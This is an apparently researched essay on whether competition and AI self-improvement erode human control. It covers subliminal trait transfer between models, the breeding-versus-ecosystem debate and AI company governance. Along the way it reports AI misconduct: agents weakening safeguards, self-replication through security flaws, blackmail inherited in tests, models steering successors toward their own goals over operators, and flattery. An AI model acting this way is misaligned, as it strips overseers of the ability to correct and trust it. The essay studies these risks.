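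However, competition to produce doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. If each automated chief executive still served its shareholders, it could warn them about the shortage of farmland and spend the company's profits on food for them. Companies would have a further reason to supply food if hungry people had money to buy it. The scenario works only if the companies also stop pursuing what their owners want. Critch expects this to happen gradually, as boards give up more of their oversight to save time. But a board that noticed the harm could bring the meetings back, unless the company would fail before the meetings helped.

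*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why people might lose the power to correct the process. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. People therefore have influence even when they don't deliberately use it by voting, striking or boycotting a product.

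If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also spend their growing profits on persuading politicians and the public not to interfere. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't.

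"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people remain prosperous, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities.

Customers select AI systems through what they buy. If households make most purchases, developers have to please them. But if most purchases are between AI-run companies, systems can spread by meeting the demands of other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues therefore identify a way human selection could weaken even if every customer remained free to choose.

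People who own the companies would still have an income and a vote, so if ownership were widespread, people could lose their jobs without losing their influence. The argument also depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stopped improving while many important jobs still needed people, their labour would give them leverage.

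### Do capital and intelligence have the same end?

The philosopher Nick Land proposed a stronger claim in his conference remarks *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that capitalism and AI have the same end. Supporters of free markets admire order that arises without a central planner. Land noticed the same idea in research on AI and complex systems, where randomly wired circuits or simple robots can produce organized behaviour. He thought the two were converging and asked where they were heading.

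Capitalism and AI do resemble each other, but this doesn't show that they share a goal. Ant colonies and stock markets both organize themselves without a planner, and that doesn't mean they have the same purpose.

Land's writing against the orthogonality thesis provides more of an argument. The orthogonality thesis is the view that almost any level of intelligence could serve almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about paper clips. Land starts from the drives Omohundro described, toward gaining resources and self-improvement, which are useful for nearly every goal. Land argues that in nature, ends have always grown out of means. Animals that ate survived, and their descendants came to seek food for its own sake. A system that puts everything into becoming more intelligent should also overtake one that holds back to protect some other goal. The surviving intelligence would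 then pursue more intelligence, just as investors reinvest capital to produce more capital.

However, a tendency to grow doesn't show that a system values growth. A pension fund may reinvest every dividend for forty years so that it can pay pensions later. During those years, it behaves just like a fund whose managers want only to make it larger, so competition favours both equally until one of them starts to spend.

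The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while Land's argument is about which would survive competition. Both could be correct, because a machine devoted to paper clips might be possible and still lose to every rival.

A company that spends money on a goal other than growth may lose to competitors that don't, depending on how much it spends. Suppose one company earns 10% a year and reinvests everything. A second earns the same but gives 1% of its profit each year to some human purpose, so it grows by 9.9%. After fifty years, the second company is only about 4% smaller than the first. If it gave away half its profit, it would be about 90% smaller. Competition can therefore eliminate expensive goals while barely affecting cheap ones, unless a tiny lead is enough to win.

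Even if market selection favoured growth, that would not make growth good. Hendrycks points out that evolution gave people an appetite for sugar and fat, which harms them when food is plentiful.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Land. Living things have to keep feeding and repairing themselves, so evolution gave them a drive to survive. Language models don't maintain themselves, and they get their goals from users' prompts. They also absorb human values and knowledge from human writing, which helps them recognize what is relevant in a problem.

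This is a good reason not to assume that a language model starts with an instinct for survival. But selection can work without one. An agent that a company depends on too heavily to remove will last longer than others, whether or not it has any drive to survive.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks has drawn the wrong lesson from evolution. The evolution of dogs also meets Lewontin's three conditions, yet most dogs are friendly, because people don't let aggressive ones breed. Natural selection, which has no foresight, tends to produce selfishness, but when people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want.

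Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this test AI is domesticated too. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 produced it by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to keep removing signs of deceit or power-seeking, because customers and regulators don't want them. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that even a hostile government would want weapons that obey it.

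Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed deadly AI. They also accept that companies in a market can together produce a result none of them intended. But they point out that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. For example, airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and flying has become much safer, with the help of better engineering and strict regulation.

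The comparison with airlines is encouraging only for faults that customers can detect, and customers are much more likely to hear about a plane crash than to notice subtly bad advice from an AI. Users' approval also led OpenAI to release a flattering version of GPT-4o, although the company later withdrew it.

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They found the comparison with farm animals too comforting because developers select for intelligence, which might make an AI harder to control, while farmers select for traits like the taste of milk, which don't make a cow harder to control.

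Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have been improving chess programs for decades, and that these programs easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that ability alone doesn't create a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can change the computers it works on. Two of OpenAI's agents used that ability to weaken the company's safeguards.

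Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about open-weight models. They think that many users copying and modifying these models for different purposes resemble an ecosystem more than a farm. Some platforms may select for systems that hold people's attention or get past filters, and adversaries select for systems that are good at attacking. Boudry answers that this is still selective breeding, even with many breeders, and that if a company sells an addictive AI, the harm comes from the company's desire for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

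That answer explains who is responsible, but the harmful trait could still be one nobody chose. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, described "unconscious" as well as deliberate selection, since farmers who keep their favourite animals can change a breed without planning to. *Moloch's Bargain* similarly found that training on an audience's preferences made advertisements less accurate. People can therefore fully control which systems get copied and still spread goals they never considered.

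Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to another weakness of breeding. As AI systems become more complex, people have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000. Used a million times a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day. Buyers in Ely and Szentes' model face the same difficulty, and the faults most likely to survive are the ones that inspection rarely catches.

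### Who decides which systems get copied?

Hendrycks and the defenders of domestication disagree mostly about whether people or competition determines which AI systems are used. Suppose a board replaces a cautious AI manager with a more ruthless one because its competitors have done so. Boudry and Friederich could say that people chose the new manager, while Hendrycks could say that competition determined the choice. For human choice to keep AI systems compliant, people must be able to notice a bad trait and reject a system that has it without falling too far behind competitors.

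People would lose control more completely if AI systems copied themselves. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. These studies show that systems can reproduce, but not that a population is evolving in the wild. Still, a system that could find its own computers would no longer have to please a customer or developer to spread. Attempts to remove it would leave the copies that were hardest to find, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

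Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape in this way eventually, but compares them to computer viruses. Security experts have fought viruses for decades without fully defeating them, but there has been no catastrophe. The comparison is reassuring as long as the defenders' tools improve about as quickly as the escaped systems.

Self-improvement could shift the decision away from people even if no AI escapes human control. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents that do well become the parents of later versions, and over time the agents get better at writing code, including their own. As Boudry points out, people chose the tests, so they still decided what counted as success.

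A developer could let AI systems write the tests, judge the results and choose which version to develop next. Those systems would themselves be products of earlier selection. If a research agent and the model that evaluates it both missed the same fault, it could pass from one generation to the next without anyone approving it. Most of this would happen inside the company, before any customer could reject the result.

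Boudry and Friederich expect a highly intelligent AI to plan its successors carefully instead of leaving them to blind selection. That is plausible, and a complete redesign could also remove small distortions that built up over many generations. But planning serves the planner's goals. If people no longer choose those goals, careful planning by AI isn't the kind of domestication that made dogs friendly.

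Self-improvement could also speed up selection. The slight distortion in the example from Ely and Szentes' model needed about 1,400 generations to become common. If a developer released a new model every three months, that would take 350 years, leaving plenty of time to notice the distortion. An automated laboratory that produced a new version every hour would reach the same point in about two months. AI systems may not need that many generations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that they could pass on what they had learned and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

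For now, people still direct most of this work. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that the line between breeding, where people direct the selection, and an ecosystem, where they don't, will be hard to govern until regulators can measure when a system has crossed it. Inside an AI company, one useful measure would be the share of the versions it keeps that were approved by a person with enough time and information to reject them. A company could score badly even if someone signed off on every version, because the reviewers might have lacked that time or information.

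## Does self-improvement make the early choice of goals matter more?

When people no longer closely review each new version of an AI system, that version's goals depend more on the systems that helped build it. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that if systems become able to build their own successors, securing them, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour will matter much more. If AI systems pass on to their successors the goals that developers trained into them for profit, a commercial choice made today could influence systems that nobody has designed yet.

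Self-improvement makes the early choice of goals matter more only if those goals survive many rounds of change and are hard for people to alter later. Choosing carefully makes little difference if the goals fade within a few generations, and people can correct a poor choice later if the goals are easy to change.

### Why early goals might last

Developers already train new models partly on text, answers and scores that older models produced. A research agent that writes training data or judges results could pass on its own dispositions, whether or not it aims to. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. They add that as AI does more of the research, people may lose both the chance to notice such problems and the expertise to fix them.

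An AI system could also pass on its goals deliberately. Omohundro's and Salib's reasoning about goal-directed systems implies that an agent able to align its successor would have reason to give the successor its own goals, even if the developer wanted different ones.

Fast progress would leave people less time to step in. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They illustrate the problem with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which at ten times the historical pace would have lasted 31 hours and given President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

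Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held the research back, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months. If it then took three months of use to discover that a model had a harmful tendency, developers would already have made as much progress as now takes two and a half years, perhaps with the faulty model's help.

Lock-in would make early goals nearly permanent. Human institutions change partly because their members die, disagree and misunderstand their predecessors. Software doesn't have to change for these reasons, since its owner can copy it exactly and compare later versions with a stored original. A developer or government far ahead of everyone else could use AI systems to keep the same aims in force for a very long time. According to Chan and colleagues, checks on power work only while nobody can think and act far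 more effectively than everyone else. If a state's work were automated, its rulers would also need the cooperation of fewer people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list value lock-in among the main challenges of an intelligence explosion. They think some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. One reason is that a company has more to gain from such an agreement before it knows whether it will win the race than after it has won.

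Exact copying is less useful to a system that improves itself, because an improved version has to differ from the original. The argument therefore depends on how well goals carry over when one model helps train a different one.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preferences from data that has no apparent connection with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

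1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", which is normally a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on a teacher model's output, a student model often names the teacher's favorite animal as its own. In the best-known case, which *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) describes, number lists from one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave another copy a preference for owls. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that violent tendencies also passed between models, even though the training data never referred to violence. But many preferences fail to transfer.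 Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* compares its results with the original ones, in which only seven of 18 animal preferences transferred.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different initial values, the numbers inside a network before any training. Their explanation is that each example shifts the student's internal numbers toward reproducing the teacher's output. If the two models started out identical, the same shift also makes the student resemble the teacher in other ways. A company would meet this condition if it made each new model by training the last one further, but not if it started afresh.

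Later experiments have given conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that they had told to love wolves. The share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, which identified the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The share was only 19.9% when the instructions named ChatGPT instead, and 12.9% when there were no standing instructions.

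Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a fixed model. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Lawrence Feng (2026) replied that full retraining needs different settings and far more data. Small LoRA additions passed on a preference from 10,000 examples, while full retraining came close to the same result only with nearly a million. A frontier developer could easily generate that much data, so this requirement offers little protection.

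Feng's results also suggest that a test could miss an inherited trait. In one run, the probability the student assigned to the word "cat" rose steadily from the start of training. Yet the student almost never named cats during the first thousand steps, and then the preference seemed to appear suddenly. A developer who looked only at the student's answers at that stage would have concluded that it had inherited nothing.

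In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of what passes from teacher to student. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, in a roughly constant direction. Training on the teacher's output teaches the student a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers used for training, students acquired almost none of the preference.

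Preferences that a single shift couldn't produce generally did not transfer either. Models may therefore be more likely to inherit simple tendencies by accident, such as a liking for owls, than the carefully balanced goals that developers most want to preserve. Helping users without deceiving anyone else, for example, involves many judgements in different situations.

Blank and colleagues' explanation also implies that transfer between unrelated models should be weak, because different models represent the same concept by different directions. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how many students developed a stronger preference than every comparison student.

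| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different initial values and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student model became worse at language, which a developer would notice.

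Tang and colleagues got more consistent results with a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the teacher gives animal names higher probabilities and the student learns to match them. But developers increasingly train models this way, and filtering the text would not remove the signal. The smallest Pythia model acquired little from larger ones, but it passed its preference to every larger one up to about 18 times its size, so a successor may inherit traits from a smaller predecessor.

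### What passes on in ordinary training

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a more realistic test than number lists. Researchers trained the untuned version of Gemini 3 Flash on another model's answers to 10,000 varied prompts. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model acquired two of that model's faults. It doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These faults largely disappeared when the answers to the same prompts came from models outside the Gemini family. The researchers doubt that this was subliminal learning in the original sense, because the two Gemini models had different initial parameter values.

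Blackmail seemed to come mostly from about 540 role-play prompts, but deleting them had almost no effect. Keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with another model's did remove the behaviour. The student also blackmailed more often than its teacher, so a fault can grow as well as shrink when it passes between models. A third trait, a tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended very little on which model was the teacher.

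In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Arthur Conmy repeated these experiments with models that anyone can download. The teacher, Gemma 4, blackmailed in essentially every trial. Nemotron, a student from another family, blackmailed in about 5% of trials before training on the teacher's answers to everyday prompts and 26% afterwards. Two smaller students hardly changed, at least one because it could barely cope with the scenario. If each later generation kept only about a quarter of the behaviour, the blackmail rate would fall below 2% within two more generations. But nobody has run the experiment over several generations, and Google DeepMind's result shows that the behaviour need not shrink each time.

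Conmy also trained a small Llama model on 20,000 answers from Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model that often repeats official positions on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Only four of the answers touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy removed them. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on such subjects, up from about 1% before training. Some of this effect may have come from other political material in the answers rather than from unrelated text.

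Together, these experiments make it likely that AI systems will pass on some unintended tendencies, especially within one developer's family of models. They are weaker evidence that systems will pass on their overall goals, because a habit of blackmailing in one contrived scenario can spread without reflecting any lasting goal.

### Would a model preserve its own goals?

An AI that deliberately preserved its goals would be more worrying than one that passed them on by accident, because it could work around its developer's attempts to stop it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, looked for signs of deliberate preservation in five downloadable models. They trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. For example, one version learned that "I" referred to its goal, and another learned that it referred to its whole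 family of models. The dialogues contained no wishes or intentions.

Hao and Ho then gave the models a scenario in which they had built a more capable successor and had to choose how to set it up. Before the special training, the models chose a successor that would follow the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and made the successor a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. Versions that identified with their exact internal numbers or with one running process, neither of which a successor could share, mostly still chose a successor that would follow the operator.

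In a second test, on the successor's training data, the trained versions gave extra weight to examples that would teach the successor their own idea of what "I" means. They did this in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the version.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and models that really trained successors might behave differently. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. In this test, the original models almost always deferred to people rather than protecting their own goals. Training on a few thousand sentences about identity changed that, even though none of the sentences recommended self-preservation. A developer could therefore accidentally encourage a model to protect its own goals when describing the character it should have.

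### Errors and costs over twenty generations

Even a small chance of losing a trait at each step adds up over many generations. Suppose every model builds one successor, which keeps a particular trait 95% of the time. The chance that the trait survives 20 generations is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If successors keep the trait 99% of the time, the chance is about 82%.

Competition can make a trait rarer even if copying is perfect. Suppose half of all AI systems refuse profitable but harmful work and the other half accept it. If the number of systems that refuse multiplies by a factor 5% smaller in each generation, their share of the population falls from 50% to about 26% after 20 generations.

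| Loss per generation | Lines that keep the trait if this share of copies fails | Share of the population, starting from half, if systems with the trait grow this much more slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% | 45% |
| 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |

If systems with the trait both grow 5% more slowly and fail to pass it on 5% of the time, their share falls to about 8% after 20 generations. These rates are invented, and the experiments so far are too varied to supply real ones. But the calculation shows that a loss too small to notice in one generation can greatly reduce the trait's share over 20.

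Developers can do much more about copying errors than about slower growth. Suppose a developer tests every successor, catches 80% of those that have lost the trait and trains them again until they pass. The chance of a successor keeping the trait then rises from 95% to about 99%, and the chance of the trait lasting 20 generations rises from 36% to about 81%. The same checks don't help a careful system that grows more slowly because it turns down profitable work. Similarly, in Ely and Szentes' model, even a slight advantage in copying eventually prevails.

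Checks on successor systems preserve whatever the tester is looking for. If an AI system does the testing and its goals differ from the developer's, each successor that passes will match the testing system's goals more closely, rather than the developer's.

Copying errors may also be systematic. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures transfers among 30 traits and finds that related traits tend to pass on together, though only between models that share a starting point. A line of models that loses one trait may therefore acquire a related one. A shift from honesty to bluntness would be a minor failure, but it would matter more if caution became a habit of hiding mistakes.

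### Could people change the goals later?

If people don't like what a model inherits, they can write new instructions, choose different training data or start again from another model. In Conmy's experiment on Chinese topics, adding 660 prompts with honest answers to a set of 20,000 other prompts reduced the share of facts that the student model denied from more than 30% to about 5%. If correction always takes so little data, the choice of goals for any one generation isn't very important.

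But Conmy knew which fault to correct. The two Gemini faults came mainly from prompts about dates and role-play, and the connection between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance. Conmy notes that finding such connections may take human judgement that is hard to automate. A developer is less likely to look for the cause of a fault that raises revenue or appears only in situations the developer never tests.

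Customers can also push a developer to correct a fault, as they may have done with OpenAI's flattering model, but only once they are using the model. And they might push in the wrong direction, by rejecting a model whose honesty or caution they find inconvenient.

AI could make correction faster. Anthropic found that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they had any effect. Bugs are easier to define than bad goals, but reviewers that improve as quickly as the systems they examine would still give people more chances to intervene than they would expect from the time available. People would also have more time if AI sped up safety research, or if it greatly exceeded human ability in fields such as mathematics long before it did so generally. Chan and colleagues accept that both are possible.

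MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a related argument for patience, that people could leave some hard choices to later AI systems that are wiser and already aligned with human interests. They think this will work for some problems, but not for those that arrive before such systems do or where the chance to act ends early. The plan also makes the early choice of these systems' goals more important, because people would be relying on the systems' judgement.

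### Higher stakes, lower odds

People who disagree about whether early steering matters are often answering different questions: how much better the future would be if good goals lasted, and how likely they are to last. Competition can increase the difference good goals would make, because it brings powerful systems sooner and pushes developers who aren't steering to pursue whatever is profitable. It can also make good goals less likely to last, because it puts developers at a disadvantage when those goals are expensive.

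Competition can make early steering either more or less worthwhile, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in a quiet market, good goals would improve the future by 10 units if they last and have an 82% chance of lasting, for an expected benefit of 8.2. In a fierce race, they would improve it by 20 units but have only a 36% chance of lasting, for an expected benefit of 7.2, so early steering would be slightly less worthwhile. If the improvement in the race were 30 units instead, the expected benefit would be 10.8, and steering would be more worthwhile than in the quiet market.

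Early choices matter most when a single developer is far ahead and progress is fast. Rivals are then too weak to exploit goals that make a system less competitive, and people have few chances to correct mistakes, so the result depends mainly on how accurately each system passes on its goals. If systems do this poorly, fast progress makes early choices matter less. Goals could drift a long way within months, and the original choice would be a poor guide to where they ended up.

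If the leading company's progress is slow, its owners can revise its AI's goals for years. The original goals then matter less than who controls the company and whether anyone can make those people change course.

When many developers are equally capable, the cost of a goal matters more, and only goals that cost developers little money are likely to last. Slow progress would at least let customers and governments see the expensive goals disappear. Twenty generations of three months each take five years, which is long enough for governments to pass a law or for buyers to learn which developers they can trust.

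At one week per generation, the same 20 generations would take less than five months. Customers would see few of the versions, so each developer's internal tests would mostly determine which ones were kept. Laboratories would still compete with each other. If careful goals made each generation's efficiency multiplier 5% smaller, a developer that kept those goals would end up with about 36% of its rival's efficiency, whether the 20 generations took five years or five months.

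The number of serious competitors could also change over time. Suppose many developers compete for ten generations before one pulls permanently ahead. A trait that began in half of all systems and slowed their growth by 5% per generation would by then be in about 37% of them. If the winner were random, its systems would have about a 37% chance of having the trait. The winner would then face little competition and could keep its goals indefinitely. Choices made shortly before a lead becomes secure could therefore matter more than those made at the start of the race, but by then competition would already have removed many of the goals that slow growth more.

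## What could hold goals in place against competition?

A goal that slows a developer's growth is likely to last only if something offsets the advantage of abandoning it. A company's legal structure can protect its managers from owners who want more profit, but not from a faster competitor. An agreement or a law can slow all competing developers together. Liability and public money can change which behaviour is profitable.

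### Charters and guardians

Directors of an ordinary company can find it hard to put the public ahead of shareholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, his offer was so generous that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders.

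Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, must also weigh the public purpose written into its charter and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Directors can therefore turn down a profitable project because it is dangerous, but they can also approve it. The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. People harmed by the company can't sue over how its directors weighed these interests, because Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders with a large enough stake.

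A benefit charter thus permits restraint without requiring it. This helps a board that already wants to be careful, because caution no longer breaches its duties. Whether the board wants to be careful depends largely on who chooses the directors.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share, which elects the other three directors and carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. New investors buy Class A shares. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), these cannot carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many the company issues.

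In principle, the trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three and replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Public shareholders have the least say unless the founders are divided. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, perhaps over how fast to develop AI, those votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to public investors.

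It is less clear who could stop a dangerous release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can halt company decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before the listing Anthropic also had to warn the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus sending such decisions to the board. If no such rule exists, the trust might have to replace directors to stop a release, and the model could be released before it did so.

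### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before that, holders of preferred stock, which earlier investors had bought, elected one of the seven directors. The founders' share now elects that director.

The listing also seems to have changed who can end the trust. In May, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried and Reiter expected this threat to stop trustees from sacrificing too much profit. Public investors now can't win a general vote without the founders, so the founders probably control any such switch.

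Investors had little objection to buying shares with so little power. Anthropic sold them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). Founder control is also common among technology companies, and Lichtenberg cites data showing that such companies have often done well after listing.

Investors have lost formal power, but they can now press the company in other ways. Anthropic has to report its results every quarter, and its employees can see the market price of their shares every day. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

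The founders also have a financial interest in the share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders promised to keep advertising out of Claude, which removes one reason to train the model to keep people talking. They also reserved the option to move more slowly for safety's sake, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage. This commitment is weaker, because it allows the company to slow down without requiring it to.

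The founders' share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups, with members serving staggered three-year terms. This would make a hostile takeover harder, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

The trust would then matter more, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its current members are the head of a global health organization, a national security expert, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Even if they are independent of investors, they may still have to rely on the company's own researchers to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

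### OpenAI's foundation

The bodies that oversee OpenAI have more explicit powers. In October 2025 the company's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. OpenAI's chief executive first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

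| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses four and the founders three | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who can stop an unsafe release? | The prospectus doesn't clearly say | The foundation's safety committee can overrule the chief executive |
| Can investors dismiss the guardians? | Probably not without the founders | No |
| Do the guardians have a financial stake? | The trust's share pays nothing | The foundation owns 26% of the company |

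The foundation's stake could make it less willing to slow OpenAI, since doing so may also shrink the foundation's wealth. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

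OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general might not last. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask to change the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### How guardians have fared

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever let self-appointed guardians override investors. The first was the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, independent directors received the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, because they thought selling there conflicted with that mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent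 rights to sell the ice cream.

The second was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Several safety-minded researchers later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can be "worse than useless".

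Two failures are a small sample, and the OpenAI case may not have tested safety. An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be now without the dismissal. The case does show that employees can defeat a board even though they have no vote, because a developer can't do much without its researchers. Many researchers are also paid partly in shares, which gives them a reason to resist decisions that would cost the company money.

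Anthropic's trust has had no comparable crisis. But in February 2026 Anthropic's board, which included directors chosen by the trust, unanimously approved the rewrite that removed the company's promise to pause. Those directors may have found the case for the change convincing. Even a board completely independent of investors can conclude that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

### Slowing down together

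An agreement among developers could change that conclusion. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, argued that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted by Reece (2026)). By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed it, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to the list copied by akrolsmir (2026).

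The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes controlling the pace to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, can build AI above a given level of capability. The number of signatures suggests that a slowdown would have support inside the companies. But signing a letter is much easier than giving up a lead, and the letter didn't commit any employer to anything.

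Anthropic supports pacing, but the only part it will do alone is letting in outside evaluators. If every developer makes the rest conditional on others joining, each can wait for the others.

Companies in a race are more likely to stop if they can see that their rivals have stopped, and evaluators can help them see this. But METR had Anthropic's permission for its eleven-week study, and an agreement would have to work even if developers wanted to cheat.

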